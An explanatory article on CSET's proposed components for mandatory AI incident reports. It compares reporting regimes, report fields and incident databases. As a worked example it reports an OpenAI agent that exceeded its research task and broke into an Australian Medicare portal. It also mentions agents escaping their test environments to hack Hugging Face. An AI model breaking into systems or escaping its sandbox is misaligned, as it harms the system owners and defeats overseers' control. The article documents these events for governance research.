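# CSET's proposed components for mandatory AI incident reports

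## What the report proposes and why it wants reporting to be mandatory

Incident reporting means telling an outside body when a technology has harmed someone, or nearly has, so that others can learn from the failure. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have done it for decades. In January 2025, when few governments asked the same of companies that build or use artificial intelligence, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a policy brief titled *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*. Ren Bin Lee Dixon, an AI policy analyst, and Heather Frase, president of Veraitech and a faculty member at Virginia Tech's National Security Institute, wrote it for policymakers, government agencies and oversight bodies.

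CSET proposes that every legally required AI incident report contain the same nine kinds of information, from the type of harm to the steps the organisation took afterwards. It also proposes that governments publish official forms based on those nine headings and that an independent agency investigate significant incidents.

The brief has "mandatory" in its title but gives no new argument for making reporting compulsory. Dixon and Frase, who wrote it, had made that case ten months earlier in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). That paper compared reporting systems in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and concluded that the United States needed a compulsory system for AI, with voluntary ones beside it. The later brief builds on that conclusion by setting out what the reports should contain. In 2024 Frase was a senior fellow at CSET and also sat on the board of the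 organisation that oversees the AI Incident Database, one of the public collections of AI failures that Dixon and Frase say fall short.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

CSET's 2025 brief takes its definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. One example in the brief is a fake image of an explosion at a US government building, which briefly pushed down the stock market in 2023. This counts as an incident whether or not the AI system malfunctioned, because the definition also covers harm from a system's use.

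A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not, either by luck or because someone or something intervened, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. A hazard is an unsafe condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet produced an event, such as the public release of an untested system. The OECD counts near misses as a kind of hazard. Dixon and Frase separate the two because they want mandatory reporting to cover near misses but not hazards. They use "AI incident" for both harmful events and near misses.

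### The case for compulsion

The "hybrid" in the 2024 title refers to three reporting channels. Dixon and Frase define mandatory reporting as a requirement that organisations report certain incidents, usually to a government agency, or possibly face legal consequences. Voluntary reporting invites individuals and groups to report, often with clear guidelines. Citizen reporting covers reports from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations. All three channels send reports to an outside body rather than a company's own help desk. They would operate within a federated framework, in which one central authority sets minimum requirements and agencies or private organisations adapt them to their own fields.

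The argument for making one of these channels mandatory is that public data on AI failures are incomplete, and those who hold the missing facts have reasons not to publish them. A legal duty to report would bring out those facts, and a common format would make them comparable.

Hardly anyone disputes that the public data on AI incidents are incomplete. The existing databases depend mostly on news reports, and even Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), who argue for a voluntary system in *Message Incoming*, think that news reports cover only a small fraction of incidents.

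The 2024 brief offers little explanation of why organisations don't report incidents, beyond noting that they lack an incentive when nothing obliges them to. Wei and Heim (2025) give more detail in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which reviews reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Across the literature, people and companies commonly gave legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if courts could not obtain them. Competition gives AI developers another reason not to report, and they have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data.

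Dixon and Frase offer two comparisons as evidence that a legal duty to report brings in more incident reports. New York State requires hospitals to report adverse events, and it recorded 11,028 of them between 1998 and 2003. Over roughly the same years, the national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, collected 176 from the state. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated 42 crashes between 2016 and 2021 that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report such crashes, and it recorded 522 from July 2021 to May 2023.

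Both comparisons are imperfect. The Joint Commission asks for reports of "sentinel events", meaning death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, which seems narrower than New York's category. The 42 crashes are the ones NHTSA chose to investigate, while the 522 are all those it recorded as more such cars came onto the road. Still, definitions alone are unlikely to explain a ratio of more than sixty to one between the two hospital systems. Other hospital evidence also indicates that voluntary systems miss a great deal. A large review of patient records, cited in *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents*, found adverse events in about 23.6 per cent of admissions, well above the rates that voluntary reporting usually picks up.

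Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the reports in MedWatch, the central database of the US Food and Drug Administration, come from manufacturers with a legal duty to report. These manufacturers make medical devices, not drugs, and their share of the reports received does not show how many incidents went unreported. Wei and Heim also cite a study of data breaches, which is more useful because it measures results. Laws that made firms report breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because firms took more care.

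The 2025 brief is meant to supply the last step, a common format, and healthcare shows why mandatory reporting is not enough without one. More than half of US states require reporting based on a list of serious events from the National Quality Forum, a nonprofit. Some adopted the list whole, some changed it, and others used it only as a starting point. Dixon and Frase point out that analysts therefore struggle to combine the states' figures into a national dataset. They consider cybersecurity a better model because it has clear instructions and fixed deadlines. This assessment is generous. Wei and Heim use the same sector as a warning, because 22 federal agencies run at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

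### The voluntary alternative

Croxton and colleagues instead asked Congress to create a voluntary national AI Incident Reporting Hub, at a cost of $10–25 million a year. Its host would probably be the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and has no enforcement role. The forms would require as little information as possible but let reporters add as much detail as they wanted. Reporters could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and contributors might get earlier or fuller access to the data. The proposal also mentions public trust, goodwill with enforcement agencies and greater safety for everyone as reasons to take part, but these seem like weak reasons for a company to report its own failure.

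The hub's main precedent, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, is stronger. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in the United States have been able to send it confidential reports. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines. NASA removes the names, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, with some exceptions. Wei and Heim count more than two million reports and call the system the gold standard of voluntary reporting. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, links it to a drastic fall in the fatality rate of US aviation but gives no figures.

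The aviation system has proved difficult to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, also under NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI may turn out more like rail, because competition discourages openness, the harms spread over many sectors, and the labour unions that help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes barely exist in AI companies. The aviation system also collects reports from individual workers rather than companies, and protection from punishment matters more to a pilot who has made a mistake than to a company worried about lawsuits and rivals.

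More importantly, aviation also has mandatory reporting. Airlines must report serious accidents, and the confidential system collects what those reports miss. The confidential system has never had to replace mandatory reporting, so its success is poor evidence that AI could do without a mandate.

Mandatory reporting can also fail. When NHTSA's rules were unclear about which defect documents car makers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers, and in one case a manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the fault at issue. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then kept quiet even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Firms that expect a lawsuit may also write less down. Wei and Heim trace part of the problem to a conflict between learning, which requires people to speak freely, and accountability, which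 threatens them with penalties. Few systems manage both. Similarly, *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that a culture of penalising staff who report incidents was a major deterrent.

Dixon and Frase propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. They accept that a mandate will miss whatever falls outside its legal scope. Voluntary reports can fill some of that gap, and allowing them may also reduce resistance to the mandate. Members of the public can report harm they have suffered themselves. European aviation suggests that the combination is workable. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), EU rules pair mandatory with voluntary reporting, require the removal of identifying details and protect the reporter from punishment.

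This answers most of the case for a purely voluntary system, but the design still has a gap. Dixon and Frase want an independent body to receive reports, yet they do not ask that the recipient of voluntary reports lack the power to punish. NASA earned the trust of aviation workers partly because it does not regulate airlines. If one regulator received both mandatory and voluntary reports, fear of punishment could keep people from reporting voluntarily.

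### Why near misses count and hazards do not

CSET's 2025 brief proposes that mandatory reporting cover near misses because they resemble incidents in everything except the outcome. Reports of near misses add data, give early warning of new risks, and can show which safeguard or circumstance prevented the harm. Figures from other fields suggest that a regulator that received only reports of harm would miss most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

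CSET's proposal would not require hazards to be reported. CSET regards them as conditions rather than events, considers them less urgent than harm that has happened or almost happened, and thinks voluntary reporting suits them better. It also fears that a system covering every unsafe condition and possible risk could receive more reports than its staff could read, and the serious ones would get lost.

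The worry is reasonable, but it applies to near misses too. If near misses outnumber harmful events by hundreds to one, they can swamp an agency even if no one reports hazards. AI makes this worse because the definition covers intercepted harm, and AI providers run automatic filters on what users type and what the system produces, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Read literally, the definition could make each dangerous answer that a filter blocks a reportable near miss. A workable law would need a severity threshold, but the brief leaves how to rate severity to later research.

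Mandatory reporting may also be a poor fit for near misses. Wei and Heim report that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and that the literature agrees that those who report their own near misses should not be punished, since nobody was harmed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) goes further and suggests rewarding firms' disclosures with protection from liability or credit from regulators. The CSET brief includes no such protection, so a company would have to report its near misses without knowing what a regulator might do with the reports.

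CSET's 2025 brief is inconsistent about what counts as a hazard. Its formal definition includes an "event" that could plausibly lead to harm, but the text then reserves the word for conditions that have not yet produced an event. The appendix describes any event that "can plausibly lead to" actual harm as reportable, which is nearly the OECD's wording for a hazard. An official drafting a law from the brief would have to decide whether a hazard can be an event or only a condition.

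Read strictly, the CSET scheme would let a developer that discovers a dangerous new capability in testing tell no one until an incident occurs. Croxton and colleagues raise this case first, and their hub would accept such a report because it covers hazards as well as incidents. Wei and Heim note that some reporting systems in nuclear power and civil aerospace accept both. However, they share the concern about overload and think AI hazards may need a separate channel, because often only expert testers can find them. Dixon and Frase have something close to a separate voluntary channel in mind. But they argue for mandatory reporting because companies seldom volunteer bad news, and that argument applies at least as well to hazards, which have no victims or witnesses to report them instead.

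## The nine components of a report, field by field

An organisation reporting an event would describe it under nine headings, which CSET calls key components. Each component has one or more elements, which are single items of information such as how long the harm lasted. There are 31 elements in all.

### How Dixon and Frase chose the components

Dixon and Frase built the list from what others already collect. The components had to be easy to use across many sectors, adaptable as AI and society change, and useful both to policymakers writing safety rules and to researchers studying harm. They preferred a practical list to a sophisticated one because they think a practical one would encourage more reporting.

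Most of the components come from existing AI initiatives. The brief's main text puts the number of initiatives at twelve, but its appendix lists fourteen: four public incident databases and ten documents, such as the OECD's definitions and US government guidance on generative AI. None fully covered all nine components. The databases usually named the AI system and the organisation using it, but had little information on how the system worked or what data it was trained on. Only one document had a systematic way of judging severity, and it was meant to assess the risks of possible uses of AI, not to rate incidents.

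Dixon and Frase also looked at two reporting systems in transport, three in healthcare and two in cybersecurity. These sectors record two items more rigorously than the AI initiatives do, namely near misses and the safeguards and policies in force at the time. Transport and healthcare reports, for example, note what lifesaving equipment and procedures were in place. The template includes both items.

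| Component | Elements |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident; near miss |
| Type of harm | Physical; psychological; economic or financial; reputational; environmental; harm to the public interest; harm to human and fundamental rights |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors; other factors |
| Severity factors | Level of severity; duration; frequency; exposed population size; distribution of harm; optionality; remediability |
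| Technical information | AI system card; AI model card; datasheet |
| Context and circumstances | Purpose of the system; sector; location; start and end dates; who reported it; safeguards and policies already in place |
| Entities and individuals | AI actors; affected stakeholders |
| Incident response | Steps taken, such as mitigation or termination |
| Ethical impact | Assessment using a UNESCO tool or the OECD AI Principles |

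### What each component is for

Under type of event, the organisation would state whether harm occurred or only nearly did, so that investigators can compare incidents with near misses.

Dixon and Frase adopted the OECD's seven categories for the type of harm. One report can list several. For example, if a shop's facial recognition system disproportionately mistakes women and Black, Latino and Asian customers for likely shoplifters, the harm may be to fundamental rights, mental health and finances. An earlier CSET framework, which Frase co-wrote, divides harm into tangible and intangible. That division adapts more easily to new kinds of incident, but Dixon and Frase decided that a new reporting system needs more descriptive categories so that analysts can combine the figures.

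The mechanism of harm covers everything that plausibly contributed to the harm, and an investigator would start looking for root causes here. Technical factors include malfunctions, security weaknesses, data poisoning (deliberate corruption of the data a system learns from) and concept drift (changes in the world that make the system's learning outdated). Other factors include weak governance, missing safeguards and misuse by users. Dixon and Frase separate the two groups partly to distinguish intentional from unintentional harm, but the division doesn't achieve that, because data poisoning is technical but deliberate and weak governance is non-technical but usually unintended. A direct question about intent would work better.

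The severity factors help regulators decide which problems to tackle first. Remediability is whether those affected can return to a position at least as good as before. Level of severity is how acutely the harm affected them, and distribution is whether it fell disproportionately on one person, group or population. Duration and frequency are how long and how often people experienced the harm. Optionality is whether they could challenge, correct or opt out of the system's output, since a wrong decision is less serious if they can quickly appeal it.

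CSET's description of exposed population size covers only the people the system harmed, although the name suggests everyone it could have harmed. The difference matters for a near miss, which may put thousands of people at risk without harming any.

The technical information consists of three documents. An AI system card describes a whole system, including its data, models and code. An AI model card covers one model's details, intended use, and training and evaluation data. A datasheet describes the training data, including their purpose, contents, collection method and recommended uses. Dixon and Frase compare these documents to nutrition labels. An investigator could use them to check whether a company used a model in a way its makers didn't intend, or whether the training data left out the people the system failed.

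Context and circumstances include the system's purpose, the sector, the dates and the place. The reporter's name is optional, since some reporting systems offer anonymity. The list of existing safeguards and policies is probably the most valuable part of this component, because it lets an investigator tell whether a safeguard failed or never existed.

The entities and individuals field lists the AI system's provider, operator and deployer. It also describes those affected, including whether they were users of the system. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, for example, would be affected but not a user.

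The last two components concern the aftermath. Incident response is what the organisation did, such as limiting the damage or shutting the system down. Over many reports, regulators could learn which responses work. Ethical impact, the vaguest component, covers the wider consequences. Dixon and Frase suggest assessing it with either a UNESCO assessment tool or the OECD's general principles for AI, but answers based on such different documents would be hard to compare. They also suggest that authorities could do the assessment, so it is unclear whether the organisation or the regulator should complete this part.

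### An example: the Medicare portal breach

The table below uses a June 2026 breach of an Australian government website to illustrate how the template might work. The answers were compiled from public accounts for this reference and are not CSET's.

The fullest timeline is in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI was using an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

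OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He described the portal's contents as non-sensitive and said a forensic investigation was under way, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the breach was unintentional. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It linked its models' activity to four government bodies, named in SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian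 government websites* (2026). By 6 October the count had reached at least five websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). In November Albanese called the direct effects minor, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) noted that the government had not released its full review.

The table uses the 10 September email as a proxy for what OpenAI knew at discovery. In the last column, only the government's review is marked as unreleased. The other entries are questions these accounts didn't answer, though OpenAI or the government may have addressed them elsewhere.

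| Component | First report (10 September) | Emerged later | Unreleased or not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of event | A "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had used | Unauthorised access to a government portal | An official view on whether it was an incident or a near miss |
| Type of harm | No evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials | Direct effects minor, according to Albanese | Final forensic findings |
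| Mechanism of harm | A weakness in the portal | The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models; OpenAI called the breach unintentional | Why the agent went beyond its task |
| Severity factors | No evidence of deleted data or continuing access | Non-sensitive statistics; at least five government websites involved in all | Number of non-public files read |
| Technical information | An OpenAI model | An internal agent, not a public product | The model's name, system card, model card and datasheet |
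| Context and circumstances | The Medicare statistics portal | 19 June; internal training and evaluation; a task about medical spending | The limits on the agent's internet access |
| Entities and individuals | OpenAI; Services Australia | Three more government bodies, in related events | A complete list of those affected |
| Incident response | OpenAI offered a briefing and evidence | Services Australia confirmed the weakness and worked on repairs; OpenAI apologised | The government's full review (unreleased) |
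| Ethical impact | No assessment | Criticism of OpenAI's delay | A formal assessment |

Even the type of event is hard to determine. Reading non-sensitive files is not obviously one of the harms in the OECD definition. The breach could be a near miss, since the agent might have reached patient records if the portal had held any. It could also be an incident if damage to the portal's security counts as harm to property. A company that thought it was neither would have nothing to report.

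The example also shows that no single organisation had all the facts. OpenAI knew what its agent had been doing, while Services Australia knew what was on the server. A report from either one alone would have left out part of the cause, because the weakness was in the agency's portal and OpenAI's agent decided to use it.

### Official forms and an investigation agency

Dixon and Frase accept that some information will not be apparent when an organisation first reports. To get the most from the template, they recommend official reporting forms and an independent investigation agency.

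Regulators would adapt the forms to their fields. They could add elements and choose between multiple-choice questions, free text and rating scales. For technical factors, a form might list biased training data, poor data quality and model drift. Voluntary reporters would get the same form with every answer optional, and members of the public could use a short version covering what happened, which AI system was involved and the circumstances.

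This flexibility could undermine the common format that CSET wants. For most elements, the brief doesn't fix the possible answers, so two regulators could follow the template and still collect data that nobody can combine. US states had the same problem after adapting a shared list of serious hospital events. A central authority would need to standardise the answers as well as the headings.

The agency would investigate significant incidents, much as the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents. Dixon and Frase want it to find out how much users trusted and relied on the AI system, which safeguards failed, and how many people the system exposed to harm. It could also estimate how likely the incident is to happen again and look for earlier cases that went unnoticed. In the Medicare breach, such an agency could have compared OpenAI's records with those of Services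 Australia.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes an informal precedent. After OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, OpenAI published a technical report and allowed METR, an outside AI evaluation organisation, to investigate. OpenAI chose to cooperate, but an agency would need the legal power to demand records from a company that refused, and the brief doesn't discuss what powers the agency should have.

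An agency also has to learn of an incident before it can investigate. According to Information Age, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have become known without the company's email.

### What should go in the first report

Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to inform those affected even with partial information. A form with 31 elements and no deadline could encourage the same delay, because a company could always say it was still gathering the answers.

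Sidhu and colleagues argue that the number of users harmed and the remediability of an incident may be hard to assess at the time of reporting, and that such fields may work better as optional or follow-up questions. Dixon and Frase identify only the incident response and ethical impact as information that becomes available afterwards, and they do not divide the rest into stages. Judging by the Medicare case, a company could quickly report who was involved, what the system did, when it happened and how the company had responded, then report causes and most severity factors later.

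The right length for a first report depends on its purpose, and Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on what that purpose should be. A report could contain enough information to explain an incident, or just flag it for investigation. Reports could also help regulators spot patterns, such as repeated incidents involving models that lack a certain safeguard. CSET's template would collect enough information to begin a causal analysis. But if an independent agency will do that analysis anyway, a much shorter first report would probably be enough for most incidents.

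Sidhu and colleagues ask whether recurrences of the same failure count as one incident or many. CSET defines the start and end dates as those of the first and last known incidents, which suggests that one report can cover a series. Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Depending on the counting rule, those incidents could produce a few reports or more than 100, which would greatly change any statistics based on them.

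### Severity, confidentiality and agent logs

The most important gap Dixon and Frase acknowledge is the lack of a severity scale. They list seven factors but give no way to combine them. In cybersecurity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates software weaknesses from 0 to 10. Transport and healthcare systems use levels that run from mild injury to death, and the level helps determine the response. Without a similar scale for AI, the proposed agency would have no consistent way to decide which incidents are "significant".

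Dixon and Frase also expect the list to need regular revision, and say regulators could narrow the range of reportable events once they have more data. The brief sets no minimum severity for a report, no deadline, no penalty for failing to report and no rule on confidentiality. Legislators could add most of these later, but confidentiality affects what companies write in the form. A datasheet may contain trade secrets, and an account of failed safeguards could help an attacker. A company will be more candid if it knows that only investigators will read such details.

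The brief doesn't mention that the technical documents (system cards, model cards and datasheets) describe a system and its data, but not what the system did during a particular event. For an AI agent, a record of what it did matters most. Even a perfect model card for OpenAI's agent could not have shown how the agent went from researching medical spending to breaking into a portal.

More recent work points to what is missing. Sidhu and colleagues want records of how users interacted with a system, what actions an agent took, and how its task or permissions changed. They also describe a 2025 framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan for analysing incidents with AI agents. It traces failures to the system (such as its training data), its circumstances (such as the tools it could use), and errors (such as misreading a request). It also specifies which activity logs and system information an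 investigator needs to tell these apart. In July 2026, before the Medicare breach became public, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cybersecurity agency, advised organisations to monitor their agents, including by logging their actions and the outcomes (ASD, 2026).

Attaching complete logs to every report would be impractical. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for other cases of agents misbehaving. Logs can also contain private information about users, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even in data that a company has tried to anonymise. It would be better for the form to ask which logs exist and who holds them, and for the law to require companies to preserve them for investigators.

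## What existing incident databases record and what they miss

Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from databases that outsiders compile. CSET's 2025 brief examined four: the AI Incident Database, the AI Incidents Monitor, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. These databases record different things, so their totals are not comparable.

### The four databases

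The AI Incident Database, launched in November 2020, is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit. Each entry describes an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Anyone can submit an incident. Editors attach at least one source to each entry, usually a news story but sometimes a legal claim or other public document. According to Atherton (2026), they added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which brought the incident numbers up to 1,618.

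The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draws on news outlets worldwide in real time and covers hazards as well as incidents. Its 27 fields include the type of harm, severity, country, industry and groups affected. In early 2025 the OECD planned to let outsiders submit reports too. In December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, roughly twelve times the AI Incident Database's total.

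That difference is weak evidence of how much harm AI causes. One recent entry in the OECD's monitor was a lawsuit in which Icecat, a Dutch data company, accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on its product database without permission. The AI Incident Database sometimes groups many events under one number. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of a US government investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports of such investigations often lack the details editors need to list each crash separately.

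The AIAAIC Repository, an independent project whose initials stand for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", also takes public submissions. Sidhu and colleagues report that it defines an incident as any sudden disruption, loss or crisis that comes to public attention and has caused or might cause harm. The AI Vulnerability Database is run by the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance and intended mainly for developers and auditors. It catalogues ways AI systems can fail, so an entry need not describe a harmful event.

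AI incident databases have few resources. In 2024 Dixon and Frase found that they relied mainly on the public for reports, volunteers for data entry, and irregular donations for funding.

### Why news reports leave gaps

Dixon and Frase found that the databases contain little information about technical details or severity. The OECD's monitor records severity, but mostly for physical harm. Its scale includes hazard, injury and death, with no obvious place for a wrongful arrest or a refused benefit.

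Most of these gaps exist because the databases rely on news reports. Reporters can usually find out who was harmed and which company's product was involved, but details of the model and its training data are harder to get because developers often don't publish them and users can't see them. Severity is also hard to judge, since an article about one victim may not show how many other people the system affected or for how long.

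News coverage also determines which incidents enter a database. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that the AI Incident Database contains too many attention-grabbing cases and probably too few mundane ones. One mundane case it does include is a Starbucks scheduling algorithm that gave workers unpredictable shifts and incomes. Some harms, such as the effect of heavy AI use on education, seldom appear as separate incidents.

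The editors' work also affects the figures. Atherton explains that the mid-2026 batch included a large group of reports from Kosovo and some older cases that editors were catching up on. A sudden rise in entries from one country may therefore mean only that someone searched for incidents there.

Mandatory reporting would fill many of these gaps, but not all. Paeth and colleagues, who include Frase, point out that a developer may not know how a customer has modified its system, and that logs may be incomplete or destroyed. It can also be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. They want reporting systems to allow for such uncertainty, but CSET's template has no field for how sure the reporter is of each answer.

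### How one incident can fit several categories

People can classify the same incident differently even when the facts are clear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many families suffered severe financial hardship, and many children went into foster care.

CSET's AI Harm Framework (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines tangible harm as observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. The families' financial losses would therefore be tangible and the discrimination intangible. Under the OECD's seven categories, the same case could count as economic harm, psychological harm and a violation of rights. Both classifications are reasonable, but a researcher couldn't add counts of "intangible" harms from one dataset to counts of "psychological"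 harms from another.

The 2025 brief favors the OECD's categories, which cover the range of harms that the other initiatives discuss. But the older division has one advantage, which is that analysts can use it to see which harms are hard to verify. Paeth and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether an intangible harm happened or only could have.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy marks each answer as "known" or "potential", and CSET could add the same labels to its template. The taxonomy covers what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault caused the harm, so it doesn't suit a malicious deepfake, where the technology worked as intended.

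Careful coding is also slow. Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and others then reviewed their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but didn't remove it. When they wrote, 214 of more than 750 incidents had CSET codes and 188 had codes for goals, methods and failures.

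### The OECD's common reporting framework

Soon after the CSET brief, the OECD published its own list of what an incident report should contain. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) began with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI incidents monitor, its portal on product recalls and its system for classifying AI. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that covered other essential details.

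Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

| | OECD framework | CSET template |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone | Organisations with a legal duty; adapted versions for others |
| Events covered | Incidents and hazards | Incidents and near misses |
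| Required content | 7 of 29 criteria | All nine components |
| Severity | Five levels, from "hazard" to "disaster" | Seven factors but no scale |
| Cause | A set list, including direct cause, failure to act and human error | Technical and other factors |
| Technical information | Short answers on whether the data, the model or several interacting systems played a part | System card, model card and datasheet |
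| Found only here | The system's autonomy, how widely it is in use, steps to reproduce the incident | Existing safeguards, duration and frequency of harm, whether people could challenge the output |

The OECD's list is easier to fill in, and its fixed answer choices would make reports easier to combine. It also suits incidents involving AI agents better, because it covers autonomy and interactions between systems. However, the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company behind it are all optional. That is reasonable for bystanders, who may not know these details, but a regulator would need companies to provide them.

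Perset and colleagues write that authorities can make more of the OECD's criteria mandatory, and may need extra guidelines to get information about causes and mitigations from those with privileged access. CSET's template could serve as those guidelines. A regulator could use the OECD's criteria for the basic facts and, for companies, add CSET's questions about safeguards and technical documents.

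### What researchers can learn from the databases

Hoffmann's CSET study shows both the value and the limits of the AI Incident Database. She used an earlier review of more than 200 incidents to identify six ways AI leads to harm, then tested them on a random sample of 200.

Three of the six mechanisms of harm are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional. AI failures include errors, malfunctions and bias. Failures of human oversight occur when people don't catch or overrule a system's mistakes. Integration harm comes from using a working system in the wrong setting, as with Starbucks' scheduling algorithm.

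AI failures were the most common factor, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48 others, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. The difference matters because it determines whether measures should target users or developers. A model card stating the intended use could settle some of these cases, but people who build AI to do harm are unlikely to submit one.

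Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is. Her many examples show that simple, single-purpose systems can do serious damage, but the evidence for her conclusion is limited because the study doesn't measure how often simple and advanced systems cause harm relative to their use. She classified most incidents in her sample as unintentional, partly because she put borderline cases in that category unless there was evidence of intent.

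*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with collisions reported to California from January 2019 to February 2025. The state requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions within ten days and to disclose their mileage every year. The database had no more than four incidents in any month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month.

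The two sets of figures were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also used a method from epidemiology to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The phases based on the database matched those based on the state's reports in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also included Tesla cars under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. The researchers excluded these only in a later part of the study.

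The database proved more useful in that later part, where they read the incident reports instead of relying on the counts. They could identify the main turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after a serious accident in 2023. News-based records seem to capture major events well but give a poor measure of how often ordinary ones happen.

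Better incident reports alone wouldn't show whether a system is becoming safer, because regulators also need to know how much people use it. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of car incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, although the decline was not statistically significant. CSET's template includes how many people an incident harmed but not how much people use the system, so regulators would need to collect usage figures separately.

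For deepfakes, no official count or usage figure exists. Researchers analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and estimated use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. After adjusting for media attention, they found a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The result held under different assumptions, but they had no independent record to check it against. Citing the CSET brief, they call for mandatory, standardised disclosure.

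### Whether mandatory reports would replace the databases

Mandatory reports would probably supplement the databases rather than replace them. Companies can report failures that journalists would never discover, as the Medicare breach showed, while databases can include harm that falls outside the law or that a company keeps quiet about. The public-health researchers also suggest that governments support independent databases as a check on industry's reports. A regulator could then look into any serious incident that appeared in the news but that no company had reported.

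The check would be much less useful in the other direction, because California's records contain far more collisions than the AI Incident Database. A lack of news coverage is therefore no reason to doubt a company's report or dismiss it as trivial.

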